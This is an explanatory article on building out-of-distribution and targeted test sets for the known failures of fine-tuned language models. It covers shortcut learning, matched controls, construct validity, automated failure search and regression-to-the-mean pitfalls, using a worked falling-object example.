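# Building Out-of-Distribution Tests for the Known Failures of a Fine-Tuned Model

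## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and targeted tests

An out-of-distribution test measures how a trained model performs on material that differs from its training data. Evaluators who know that a language model fails in a particular way can build such a test around that failure. They take problems like those the model trained on and change only one thing, such as a number, a name, the number of steps or the problem's size. The practice developed because models scored close to humans on standard test sets but made mistakes on trivial variations of the same questions.

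Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, whose contents outsiders usually do not know. Fine-tuning is further training of this already trained model on a narrower set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers; in reinforcement learning (RL) it produces answers of its own and receives a reward for good ones. SFT has a simple objective. Given a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

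L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ)

The fine-tuning loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example answer. It doesn't depend on how the model computes those probabilities, so any rule that predicts the example answers well gives a low loss.

In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to manage purchasing decisions in a simulator. Each training example contained the policy, the current state and the correct decision for every pending action; 3,000 scenarios yielded 12,748 examples. The model had to withdraw an action if the evidence behind it no longer held, unless alternative support survived. With the same prompt, the four fine-tuned versions agreed with the correct policy on 77–92% of decisions, compared with 45–63% for three models without the extra training. Yet the version trained on the original scenarios wrongly withdrew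 26 of 34 actions that still had support, while the three versions whose training data included surviving alternatives withdrew none or one. Average accuracy concealed this failure mode, a kind of error that recurs under describable conditions. The cause is less certain, since Abouzahra trained each version only once and the data with surviving alternatives differed from the original data in several ways.

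### What a random held-out split can hide

The usual way to check a model is to shuffle the collected data, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test data is then in-distribution, which means it comes from the same source and was collected in the same way as the training data. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without the intended reasoning.

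*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position, and it learned to use position. It did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere. A larger held-out set would not have revealed this failure, because every image in it would have had the same arrangement.

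Real language data contain such arrangements too. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MNLI, a large crowdsourced training set for this task, for cases in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of these cases and failed to in 261, so the rule "if all the words match, answer yes" is right about 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a second crude rule would classify those correctly.

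In-distribution results can even suggest the opposite of what happens on other data. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to answer questions about videos and tested both with the video and with the question text alone. On data like the training set, the video contributed more to accuracy after fine-tuning than before. On a different benchmark, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with the video did not change. The model had replaced some of its use of the video with guesses based on the question's wording.

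### What counts as out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the fine-tuning data in a specific way, which needs to be stated because there are several possibilities. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the distribution of inputs x and correct answers y as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, so the questions look different but the rule that links them to answers stays the same. In a label shift, the same input has a different correct answer. In a full shift, both p(x) and p(y | x) change. A label shift alone makes a poor test because nothing in the input indicates which answer the evaluator now wants. Stating the new rule in the prompt makes the test fair, but it also changes the input.

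Test data for a fine-tuned model can differ from the fine-tuning set, the pretraining corpus, or both. The evaluator can normally inspect the fine-tuning set, but the pretraining corpus may be secret or too large to search usefully, and it may already contain the test's "new" material. Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, made their tests by withholding whole topics, text domains and languages from fine-tuning, and warned that large models might have been pretrained on the withheld material. A model can therefore look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that never establish the difference between training and test data. They reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that the share of such studies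 was growing, which they considered a step in the wrong direction.

One solution is to use a small model instead of a large one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested it on stories with typing errors. This gave good grounds for calling the test material new. However, a small model may not behave like a large one. For large models, testers can defend only the narrower claim that the items are new relative to the fine-tuning data. This limitation weakens a pass more than a failure, because earlier exposure could explain a right answer but would hardly explain a wrong one.

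### Three kinds of test

Besides the random held-out split, evaluators often use a general test from another domain, which keeps the same task but uses data that someone else collected elsewhere. Such tests take little work because the datasets already exist, but how much they measure varies widely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, trained a model to classify the sentiment of Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, so the supposed shift did not lower its score. On DynaSent, a collection that includes sentences people wrote to fool such models, it scored 47.4%. That drop shows that the model has a weakness but doesn't identify it.

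A general test may also fail to expose a shortcut that researchers already know about. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and ranked them by accuracy on datasets from other sources and, separately, by reliance on five documented shortcuts. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from questions that a shortcut solves to questions that it does not. They then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation. Rankings by accuracy on two popular outside datasets, NaturalQuestions and SearchQA, scored 0.09 and 0.25, while rankings by in-distribution validation accuracy scored 0.70. Some other outside datasets scored higher than that, so the choice of dataset matters a great deal.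 Outside datasets can miss shortcuts partly because they often reward the same ones, and models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on these datasets learned the same shortcuts.

A targeted test set is instead designed around a suspected failure, so that a model with that failure scores badly on it. The classic example is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built for the word-matching rule and two narrower variants of it. Half of its pairs are like "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where all the words match but the right answer is no. In the other half, the words also match but the right answer is yes. These pairs are a control set, which means they are matched to the targeted items except for the feature under test. The matching is not exact, but both halves use the same simple vocabulary and have the same word overlap. The gap is the difference in score between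 the targeted items and their controls.

The four models in that study all scored well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was yes, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the answer was no. Guessing would have given 50%, so scores near zero are stronger evidence that the models consistently followed a wrong rule than scores near chance would have been.

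Even so, researchers using HANS can only infer the shortcut from a model's behaviour. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) deliberately plants one. During training, a signal agrees with the correct answer; at test time, the format is unchanged but the signal no longer agrees with the answer. One such signal was whether the answer stood at an even or an odd position in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The experimenters could then count how often a model gave the answer that the signal predicted, and models trained on full chains of thought did so frequently.

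### From test suites to contrast sets

Hand-built test sets are older than neural language models. In the 1990s, developers of translation software used "test suites" that systematically covered grammatical phenomena, including rare ones that a sample of ordinary text would miss. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), these suites fell out of use for about two decades, then came back as "challenge sets". *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) offers one for English–French, built around points where the two languages diverge. It treats the set as a complement to random samples of real text, which are still needed to predict performance on new text.

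*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models by adding to each SQuAD paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, made by swapping names, numbers and adjectives. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human scores fell by 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from several candidates, and by 13.1 points when the most damaging candidate was used, though Jia and Liang attributed much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes.

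A year later, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from a model's errors. They sorted misclassified examples by apparent cause and generated large test sets for the main causes. One manipulation added "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which doesn't change its logical meaning. With this addition, the accuracy of the strongest model on the standard test fell from 74% to 47%. The same model got 15% on pairs that differed by an antonym, where random guessing would get 33%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey, credits this work with the term "stress-test" and mentions a follow-up idea of retraining a model on part of the challenge data to see whether it had failed only because it had seen too few such examples.

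Two proposals from 2020 tried to make such testing routine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid of basic abilities (negation, names, the order of events) against types of test. Some tests are simple questions with known answers. Others edit an input in a way that should leave the output unchanged or shift it in a known direction. Many items come from a template, which is a problem with slots for numbers, names or other parts. A program fills the slots to generate hundreds of variants. One fine-tuned model identified duplicate questions with 91.3% accuracy on held-out data, but failed 96.8% of the items that tested whether it could distinguish asking if someone *is* an adviser from asking if they *used to be* one.

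Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred hand edits by experts. The editor changes a test item slightly, usually so that the right answer changes, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. Model performance fell by up to 25% on contrast sets built for ten datasets. Their one departure from the stress-test approach was that editors should work without seeing any model's output, so that the set would not be biased towards one model's quirks. An evaluator testing for a known failure of one model accepts that bias on purpose, although it makes the set less suitable for comparing that model with others. Gardner and colleagues also conceded that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can reveal that a model has the wrong rule near some item, but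 no finite set of edits can confirm that it has the right one.

### The 2023 comparison of robustness tests

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked which existing tests were still informative. They collected pairings of a training set with a test set from 177 research papers from 2020–2022, and kept those whose training set appeared in at least four papers. That left 101 pairings on 13 training sets. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on each training set and averaged the results of three runs.

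For 14 pairings of an in-domain and an out-of-domain test set, at least one model scored above 90% on the in-domain set and no more than three points lower on the other. Gupta and colleagues concluded that further work on those pairings would teach little about robustness. Other pairings remained hard, and models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI, another inference dataset, but badly on a third, DNLI. Meeting the criterion doesn't show that a model is robust, since a shortcut may work in both datasets.

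Sentiment classifiers now passed their targeted tests, but inference and duplicate-question models still made many errors on theirs. Among inference models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy, the best result on two of the three parts of HANS was only about 70%. All the duplicate-question models exceeded 89% on held-out data, yet their CheckList accuracy went as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, though not always. These models are small by 2026 standards, so their scores are more out of date than the test method.

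The comparison also revealed a problem with the tests. Automatic attacks edit words until a model changes its answer, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%, to check whether the edits to the inference items had changed the correct answer. For three of the five attack methods, GPT-4 judged that they had in about 40% of cases, so a model that changes its answer on such an item may well be right.

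### Four changes to the training problems

Most targeted tests of fine-tuned models rely on one of four changes. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| Change | Fine-tuning data | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| New constant | Falling stones on Earth, with gravity at 9.8 m/s² | The same problem on Mars, with gravity given as 3.7 m/s² |
| Unfamiliar entity | Paris is north of Lyon and Lyon is north of Marseille; is Paris north of Marseille? | The same question about three invented towns |
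| Combined steps | Some problems convert miles to kilometres; others work out fuel use from kilometres | Fuel use for a trip given in miles |
| Harder instance | Products of three-digit numbers | Products of six-digit numbers |

A model could answer the question about Paris from pretraining, without using the two premises, but it can't do that with invented towns. In the other rows, a model that has absorbed 9.8 as part of the procedure will use it on Mars, and one that learned two conversions as separate kinds of question may not chain them.

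Each change can also introduce an auxiliary demand, something an item requires besides the ability under test. A six-digit product requires many more intermediate digits, and a single copying error makes the answer wrong even if the method is sound. The tokenizer may split an invented name into odd tokens. A scorer that accepts only one answer format also requires the model to produce that format. These demands affect construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and matched controls are the main defence against them. For the fuel problem, the obvious controls test each of the two steps separately, with the same numbers. If the model gets the conversion wrong on its own, its failure on the combined item is no evidence about whether it can combine the steps.

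## Turning a known failure into a test set

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on school problems about falling objects. Each problem takes one step to solve, uses a gravitational acceleration g of 9.8 m/s² and has a starting height of at most 100 m. The model does well on held-out problems of the same kind, but users complain about wrong answers to problems set on other planets. To build a test from these complaints, the developer collects the errors, states a hypothesis about their cause, chooses one feature to change and writes matched controls. A program then computes the answers, and people or a second solver check the items. Before running the model on the test set, the developer decides which results to compare and finalizes the set.

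### From errors to a hypothesis

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) points out that a single wrong answer reveals little about its cause, so the developer first groups the errors. Sorting them by subject is easy but often misleading. Ten wrong answers about Mars might come from a difficulty with Mars, with any value of g other than 9.8, or with division by 3.7. The developer therefore needs the complete prompts and answers, including any chain of thought, and some similar problems that the model got right. If the model correctly works out the weight of a rock on Mars, neither Mars nor the number 3.7 is likely to be the whole problem.

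A useful hypothesis predicts which wrong answer the model will give. An object dropped from height h lands after

t = √(2h/g)

An object dropped from 20 m takes 2.02 s to land if g is 9.8 m/s², ignoring air resistance. If the problem gives g as 5 m/s², the right answer is 2.83 s. A model that always uses 9.8, whatever the problem states, will still answer 2.02 s, so that answer identifies the failure. A model that is only bad at arithmetic with unfamiliar values would give many different wrong answers.

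Setting g = 5 has a drawback, though. A model that uses the stated value but forgets the 2 in the formula gets √(20/5) = 2.00 s, only 1% away from the 2.02 s that comes from using 9.8. Changing the height doesn't help, because the first mistake always divides it by 5 and the second by 4.9 before taking the square root. A scorer that rounds to one decimal place would count them as the same answer. Adding some items with g = 3 solves this. From 20 m, the right answer becomes 3.65 s, while forgetting the 2 gives 2.58 s and using 9.8 still gives 2.02 s. It helps to calculate what each mistake would produce before choosing the numbers.

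### One change at a time

If the training problems never mentioned g, a test item that states "g = 5" differs from them in two ways, since it has a new number and an extra piece of information. The control should therefore be the same problem with the old value stated ("g = 9.8"), so that only the number differs. Comparing this control with a version that leaves g out shows whether the extra information alone disturbs the model.

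The developer may suspect other weaknesses too, and can test for them by changing the problem. They can replace the stone with an invented object, such as a "trellick", or raise the height to 2,000 m. They can also add a second step by asking how far a cart has rolled when the stone lands, if the cart sets off at 3 m/s when the stone is released. The developer tests each change alone first, then combines it with the others.

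| Version | Right answer | Answer if the model keeps 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Control: stone, 20 m, g stated as 9.8 | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |
| g stated as 5 | 2.83 s | 2.02 s |
| Invented object | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |
| Second step | 6.06 m | 6.06 m |
| Height of 2,000 m | 20.20 s | 20.20 s |
| g stated as 5, with second step | 8.49 m | 6.06 m |
| All four changes | 84.85 m | 60.61 m |

The new name doesn't change the physics, so any drop in accuracy is due to the name. The long fall takes more than four times as long as the longest fall in training, which lasts 4.52 s. But 2,000 m is 100 times 20 m, so the answer is ten times the old one and has the same digits. A failure is therefore unlikely to come from harder arithmetic. A real stone would meet far too much air resistance to fall freely for 2,000 m, and a model's response might reasonably point this out. Both the long and short falls must include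 an instruction to ignore air resistance, because including it in only one would create a second difference between test and control.

If we go straight to the item with all four changes, a failure won't show which changes caused it. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated agent that must fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall hides it, and find a way there. If it fails, it could lack any of these abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that need complicated navigation, and on others that need memory, it most likely fails because it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

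Burden and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model. The evaluator labels every task with what it demands, and the program estimates the agent's abilities from its pattern of successes. For 68 entries in a competition, tested on 69 tasks of finding and reaching a reward, the probability of success was roughly

σ(navigation ability − navigation demand) × σ(visual ability − visual demand)

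plus a term for noise, where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two parts multiply because good eyesight is no use to an agent that can't steer. Some agents in the middle of the field turned out to have noticeably different strengths. The method works from one agent's results and needs no population of other agents, which suits someone who has a single fine-tuned model to examine. It does depend on the evaluator labelling the demands correctly.

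Combined items are still worth including because a model may handle each change alone but fail when two occur together. Their wrong answers can also show which change the model missed. On the item with g = 5 and the rolling cart, an answer of 6.06 means that the model did the second step correctly but used the old constant. An answer of 2.83 means that it used the new constant but stopped before the second step.

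### Answers, checks and a frozen set

The program that fills the template's slots should also use those values to compute the right answer and the answers that known mistakes would give. Grading should allow for rounding. A model that rounds the fall time with all four changes to 28.28 s and then multiplies by 3 gets 84.84 m instead of 84.85 m. A tolerance of 0.2% accepts both answers but still distinguishes 2.02 from 2.00.

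If the formula in the program is wrong, every item will have the same error. A second solver should therefore use a different method, such as simulating the stone's fall in tiny time steps until it reaches the ground. Another language model is a weaker check, since two models can make the same mistake. People are better at catching faults in the wording, such as a missing start time for the cart.

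These checks matter more as evaluators write fewer items by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. It recommends verifying the quality of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

Next, the developer writes down in advance which comparisons to make. The main one here is accuracy with g = 5 against accuracy with g = 9.8 on otherwise identical problems. A second is the share of wrong answers that match the retained constant. If most wrong answers match something else, the hypothesis is doubtful even if the accuracy gap is large. Choosing comparisons in advance matters because four changes, each present or absent, make 16 versions of every problem and 120 possible pairs, some of which will differ by chance. The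 developer should also specify how many items the main comparison needs to distinguish a real difference from chance variation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Freezing the set means saving the items, answers, prompts and scoring code before exposing the fine-tuned model to any of them. An evaluator who rewrites items after looking at the scores can unintentionally produce almost any gap. If the developer later finds a faulty item, they should remove it and its matched partner for every model and record the change. Keeping some items private also helps. Bean and colleagues point out that developers gradually select techniques that happen to suit a widely used benchmark, which has much the same effect as leaking its items.

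### Testing the model before fine-tuning

A gap in the fine-tuned model's scores doesn't show that fine-tuning caused it. The out-of-distribution items may simply be harder, or the original model may have had the same weakness. The developer has to run the untuned model, the version from which fine-tuning started, on the same items. Suppose the results are these:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap |
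|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Change | +30 | +5 | +25 |

Fine-tuning raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 5 points, even though the gap grew by 25. Someone who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to handle anything new. Accuracy improved most on questions close to the training data, but the fine-tuned model is still slightly the better choice for questions about other planets. If its second score had been 40%, the gap would have been even larger, and the model would have become worse outside its training range. A report should give all four scores because the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether out-of-distribution accuracy rose or fell.

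Percentage points can also mislead when accuracy is near 100%. One alternative is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. On that scale, a fall from 99% to 98.5% is about as large as a fall from 60% to 50%. In the example above, the gap grows from 0.41 to 2.00 in log-odds, so the conclusion holds on both scales, though it won't in every case.

Averages also hide changes on individual items. On a test of 100 items, a rise of 5 points could mean that the fine-tuned model gained 5 items and lost none, or gained 15 and lost 10. The lost items are worth examining. If the untuned model answered 2.83 on one of them and the fine-tuned model answers 2.02, that is good evidence that training on 9.8 displaced something the model could do before. If both models answer 2.02 on an item, the problem is older than the fine-tuning.

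The comparison must also be fair to the untuned model, which was not trained on the answer format. It may write a paragraph that ends in the right number and get no credit from a strict scorer. Giving both models a few worked examples in the prompt reduces this problem, as does using a scorer that accepts any clear statement of the answer. Otherwise, part of the 30-point improvement may come from better formatting.

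### Auxiliary demands

Answer format is an auxiliary demand. Developmental psychologists have argued about such demands for decades, because a young child may fail a task by misunderstanding the question. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish auxiliary demands from the difficulty of the task itself. For example, putting an arithmetic problem in a story adds an auxiliary demand, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder.

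Their experiments measured each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. To test grammar, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, and separately checked which one it gave a higher probability. For word prediction, they either asked the model what word was likely to come next or read its probability for the right word directly. For number-pattern analogies and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the model either had to write out the solution or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the alternatives.

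Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. The advantage of the low-demand method generally shrank as models grew. This decrease was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for the puzzles, and the Pythia models hardly followed the pattern in the analogies and puzzles. Results were similar when Hu and Frank tested ten snapshots of a single model during training. On both tasks they tried, the low-demand method revealed the ability earlier. A researcher using only the high-demand method would have concluded that the smaller or less trained models lacked abilities they partly had.

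These models are old now, and the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence about current large systems. The effect still matters to anyone comparing a fine-tuned small model with a large one, because the same awkward format may lower the small model's score more. The low-demand score is not always more trustworthy, though. If users need the model to write an answer, knowing that it prefers the right option in a list doesn't help them much.

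For the fall problems, the developer can test the side requirements in separate items, where the model only has to compute √(40/5), copy the value of g from the problem, or write a given number in the required format. If the model can't compute √(40/5), most of its wrong answers with g = 5 are uninformative, although an answer of 2.02 would still suggest that it used the old constant. Bean and colleagues recommend such baselines, and suggest allowing retries so that a formatting slip doesn't count as a failure of the ability being tested. They found that 21.1% of benchmarks required specific output formats that could themselves be challenging. Side requirements can be hard to spot. For instance, researchers have disagreed over whether models that failed letter analogies in a rearranged alphabet lacked analogical reasoning or just miscounted letters.

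### What the score entitles anyone to claim

Construct validity depends on the claim as well as the test. The fall items strongly support the claim that this model uses 9.8 for gravity when a problem states another value. They provide weaker support for the claim that it ignores stated constants in general, and testing that would require items about springs, exchange rates and so on. They provide almost no support for the claim that it can't reason about physics.

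Many benchmark papers leave the claim vague. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 47.8% of the papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of all the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate because classifying the papers takes judgement, and when two of the 29 reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

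Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, in detail. They judged it generally valid for grade-school maths but less convincing as a measure of logical reasoning, because each problem also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark doesn't measure these skills separately. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to remove the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest instead accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and evaluating it during scoring, so that every model gets the same help. A fall test could also accept an expression, such as "√(2 × 20/5)", to test the choice of constant separately from the calculation.

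Psychologists also check validity by comparing tests with each other. Two tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks by comparing how each one ranked 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability did. In some cases, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a popular measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

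As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since two benchmarks may reasonably define "bias" differently. The finding about format also applies to targeted tests. If every item about a changed constant is multiple-choice and every other item asks for a written answer, the gap in scores may come from the format. Repeating the main comparison in a second format is an easy way to check.

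Researchers don't agree on what establishes validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes three influential accounts. The nomological account defines an ability by its relations to other abilities, so a valid test must correlate with other tests as theory predicts. In the inferential account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score with a particular interpretation or use. The causal account requires the ability to exist and to help produce the score. A targeted test with controls fits the inferential account best, because it provides evidence for one stated interpretation. To satisfy the causal account, the developer of the fall test would have to look inside the model for whatever supplies the value 9.8.

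Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the authors of the 445-benchmark review, tried to put numbers on the problem. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. Standard factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores, found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance shared between the sets. It looked like general ability but correlated with the models' size. Kearns's alternative takes size into account explicitly:

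B = L[w log n] + E

B holds the transformed scores, and n is the number of parameters in each model. The weights w describe how strongly each underlying ability depends on model size, L describes how much each set of questions draws on each ability, and E is measurement error. The resulting abilities were easier to interpret. One mattered most for tasks with simple lists and formulas, and another for tasks where a model had to keep track of changes over several steps.

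Kearns then hid one set of questions at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. The new method had a lower error than an existing one on 12 of the 19 hidden sets, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method is therefore a promising way to describe benchmarks, but it has not been shown to measure them better. It also needs scores from thousands of models, so a developer with only one fine-tuned model and its untuned predecessor has to rely on controls.

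### Automated search for weaknesses

Programs can also look for failures before users complain. Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM starts with questions from existing benchmarks and uses a language model to write new ones. A broad search produces questions on topics unlike those already covered, and a local search makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or an attribute. The question-writing model can search the web and run Python code to work out the right answer. Another model then judges whether the target model's answer matches it.

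The program decides where to look next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing software. Each question is a point in a tree, and new questions grow from it as branches. At each step the program moves to the branch with the highest value of

failures/visits + β√(log(parent's visits)/visits)

The first part favours questions whose variants have often produced failures. The second favours questions the program has rarely tried. β sets the balance between them.

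Once it has enough failures, ProbeLLM groups them by a combined description of the question and the error, so that each group contains similar mistakes even if their topics differ. A language model then summarizes each group. To keep it from describing the weakness too broadly, the program shows it typical and borderline failures, each paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. In one group, on database design, the target model wrote that it would remove duplicated information, but then stored the author's name in both the books table and a separate authors table. The paired successes are a good starting point for a control set, though the program chooses them by similarity and doesn't ensure that only one feature differs between each pair.

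In tests on 12 models, between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced errors, depending on the model and the source benchmark. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter one. The failure groups are more useful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, existing benchmarks yielded 2 groups and ProbeLLM yielded 11; for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 4 and 19. However, between 32% and 51% of the cases fitted no group in the five target models for which Huang and colleagues reported this figure.

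*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Google DeepMind, tries to predict which questions the target model will fail before it answers them. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates each question's chance of failure and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimates start from other models' results on the same questions, or from the similarity between a new question and old ones. The program then picks the questions it is least certain about from those likely to cause a failure. It can also ask a language model to find what the chosen questions have in common and write something harder. One version assigns a new topic each time, because otherwise the language model tends to repeat the topic of the examples, such as counting apples.

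With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, ProEval's guided generation of grade-school maths problems produced failures 21–31% of the time, compared with 7% for unguided generation. The advantage was less consistent on questions that require unstated reasoning steps, where the guided versions produced failures 26–40% of the time and the unguided one 30%. ProEval can also estimate a model's overall accuracy from very few answers, but only if the target resembles the source models in its data. In one case study, poorly matched source models increased the error of the estimate by up to 100 times. ProEval filters out dissimilar models and gives no estimate if too few remain, which may well happen for a fine-tuned model with an unusual weakness.

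Both systems are best suited to the first stage of building a test. ProEval prompts for harder questions, so it may change several features at once. Any set of items chosen because a model failed them will also overstate the model's failure rate. The developer still has to form a hypothesis from the results and write new items with controls.

The other risk is faulty test items. Five people checked a sample from ProbeLLM and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. ProbeLLM recorded an average error rate of 29% for GPT-5.2. If 6 in every 100 reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered all 6 of those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be false. The search may make this worse because it returns to topics where it has recorded failures, and it will record many false ones on topics where the question-writing model is unreliable.

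Huang, Zeng and colleagues solved 80 generated questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro, the model that wrote them, had answered 8 incorrectly. On 5 of the 8, the target model gave the same wrong answer, which would have counted as a success. It gave a different wrong answer on 2 and the right answer with faulty reasoning on the last. They concluded that the true failure rate was higher than the recorded one. Eight questions are weak evidence, and the result probably depends on the target being weaker than the model that writes the questions. A specialist model that outperforms the question writer in its own field would often be right where the reference answer is wrong, and the scorer would record those correct answers as failures. This can't happen in the same way with the fall problems, because a formula supplies the answers and a simulation can confirm them.

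## Tests made from questions the model got wrong

The quickest way to build a hard test is to keep the questions that a model got wrong. Developers collect these from user complaints, and benchmark builders use the same method to remove questions that are too easy for current models. But a language model usually samples its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The failures from a single run therefore include questions that the model would get right on most runs.

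Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems. The model has a 90% chance of solving each of the first 500 and a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. The developer runs the model once, collects the failures, applies a fix that does nothing, and tests those failures again. On average, this happens:

| Chance of a right answer | Problems | Wrong on the first run | Of those, right on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
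| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 170 |

The useless fix seems to repair about 170 of the failures, or 57%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for its bad results usually does better next time, because bad luck helped put its members in the group. The reverse happens with the 700 problems the model solved on the first run. The model gets about 170 of them wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy stays at 70%. A developer who retests only the failures won't see these new errors.

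If p is the chance of a right answer on a given problem, the share of failures that an unchanged model will get right on a second run is

mean of p(1 − p) / mean of (1 − p)

which is 0.17/0.30 in the example. Overall accuracy doesn't determine this share. A model that always solves 700 of the problems and never solves the other 300 also scores 70%, but it would repair none of its failures by luck. A model with a 70% chance on every problem would repair 70% of them.

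*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) found this effect in a real experiment that trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had proposed. Accuracy seemed to rise after the first round of training, but the original model's answers had influenced the choice of exam items. On a fresh exam of 2,340 items, chosen without regard to those answers, the original model got 8.3% right and the first-round models averaged 8.7%, a difference well within chance. The first-round models got about 82 items right that the original model had missed, and missed about 72 that it had got right. Later rounds brought real gains, and the average reached 16.7% after the third.

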